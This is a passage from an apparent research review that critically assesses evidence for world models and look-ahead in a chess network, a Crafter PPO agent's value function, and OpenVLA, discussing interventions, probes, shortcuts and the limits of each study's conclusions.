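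The mechanism also depends on the kind of position. The head that carries information back from the third move was most important when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, as when it captures the piece that has just moved. Such replies occurred in 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected, compared with 47% before selection, so their averages mostly describe these positions. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

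Jenner and colleagues had examined only one line of play per puzzle. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line, Cruz found that disrupting the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. If the network stored only its preferred plan, there would be no particular reason to expect it to switch to the right alternative, so this is evidence that it represents more than one possible future.

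The network doesn't always play the move that its look-ahead supports. Sandmann and colleagues cancelled the contributions of later layers to see which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. Using selection criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output did not. The evidence of look-ahead was similar to that in solved puzzles, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. About 87% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead of the solution.

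Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to late layers that favour safe play. Steering the activations away from safe play recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles. The chosen move therefore does not show everything the network has computed, so methods that recover transitions from an agent's choices may miss some of it.

In 97% of these puzzles, the network gave a better value to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move it played. But Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the resulting boards as input, so the comparison shows that it can evaluate those boards but doesn't show whether it can produce them.

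### A value function in Crafter

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft where the agent gathers resources, makes tools and tries to stay alive. They used PPO, which learns a value function alongside the policy. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. It has no memory and sees only part of the map.

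Naderi and colleagues changed one or two features of an observation, kept everything else fixed, and checked whether the predicted values followed the order that the game's rules imply. For example, mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, so the value should be highest when both are present and lower if either or both are missing.

| Features changed | Expected result | Observations | Result as expected |
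|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, iron pickaxe | highest value with both | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron, stone pickaxe | highest value with both | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| Ripeness of a plant | higher value when ripe | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Visible water, water level, health | water adds most when level and health are both low | 9,473 | 82.3% |
| Visible cows, food level, health | cows add most when level and health are both low | 9,692 | 83.2% |

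If the values were in random order, the state with both a diamond and a pickaxe would rank first a quarter of the time, and the state with a ripe plant half the time. The value function responds to the right combinations of features. A network that had only associated diamonds with reward would value a diamond just as highly without the pickaxe.

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the value function contains an implicit world model, but a simpler explanation is enough for these results. They took the diamond, iron and plant observations from just before the agent collected the item. In training, observations like these came just before a reward, so a network could learn to give them a high value without representing what happens next, such as that mining a diamond removes it from the map and adds it to the inventory. The experiments changed the network's input and recorded its output, so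 they also don't show how it computes the value.

The value function also relies on a shortcut. Since each achievement is rewarded only once, a full inventory usually means little reward remains. When Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of early and late observations from the same episode, the late inventory lowered the predicted value of both observations in 89.1% of episodes. This shortcut can hide knowledge of the rules. Mining stone requires a wood pickaxe, but the value was typically lower with stone and a wood pickaxe than with stone alone, because the extra tool was a sign of progress. The order of predicted values is therefore weak evidence for or against a network having learned a rule.

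A similar account could explain the agent's behaviour near lava. In 69% of the 10,000 test episodes, it walked into lava, which ends the episode and avoids the penalty for slowly losing health. In 72% of those cases, the predicted value just beforehand was negative. Adding a penalty of 2 for dying stopped this behaviour. An agent can learn to choose lava when the predicted value is negative by comparing the rewards that followed each choice, without learning a rule for how lava changes the environment. All these results come from one training run per reward scheme.

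### State changes in OpenVLA

OpenVLA is a transformer with 7 billion parameters that receives images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. According to the background section of *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025), it was trained by behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. Molinari and colleagues present OpenVLA as an agent trained with reinforcement learning and count behavioural cloning as a special case, but behavioural cloning involves no reward and no learning from the results of the network's own actions. Evidence from OpenVLA therefore concerns what a network can learn by imitation.

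Molinari and colleagues represented each moment by the average of OpenVLA's image embeddings, the vectors that enter its transformer layers. They trained probes to predict how this average would change over the next $K$ steps. Predicting the change is harder than predicting the next embedding, which is nearly the same as the current one. Each probe used averaged activations from one of four layers, sometimes with the embeddings as well. The data came from 400 episodes in four groups of robot tasks, and the table gives the range of the best probe's $R^2$ across the groups.

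| Steps ahead | Best $R^2$ on test data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 to 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.16 to 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.33 to 0.55 |
| 30 | 0.52 to 0.67 |

These probes did better than probes on the embeddings alone in every group and at every distance. The advantage was less consistent for an early version of OpenVLA, which suggests that the advantage depends partly on training. But averaging the embeddings discards much of the information about where things are in the image. Later layers can combine information from different parts of the image before the averaging, so their activations may simply describe the present scene better.

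A more basic problem is that the probes predict what follows from OpenVLA's own behaviour. If $\pi(s)$ is the action that a policy takes in state $s$, and the environment is deterministic, the next state is

$$s_{t+1}=T\bigl(s_t,\pi(s_t)\bigr).$$

If an agent in the four-state environment always goes left at A, a probe that recognises A can predict the next state, B, perfectly, even if the network contains no information about where going right leads. The same applies to a robot arm reaching for a cup, because a probe can predict the coming change from the current scene and the intended movement.

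The rise in $R^2$ over longer periods is compatible with this explanation. A change over 30 steps depends on many later actions, so a network that represents the goal of the task could support good predictions without encoding a rule for the effect of any single action. Molinari and colleagues attribute the rise to noise, which makes up more of the change over one step than over 30.

The probes could therefore be detecting a plan, a description of the scene or a transition rule. An experiment could distinguish these by keeping the scene fixed, supplying different actions, and testing whether a probe can predict each result from the network's activations. The probe's training data would have to include actions that OpenVLA would not normally choose, and the test should use new combinations of scenes and actions. Showing that OpenVLA uses a transition rule would still require intervening on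 its activations.
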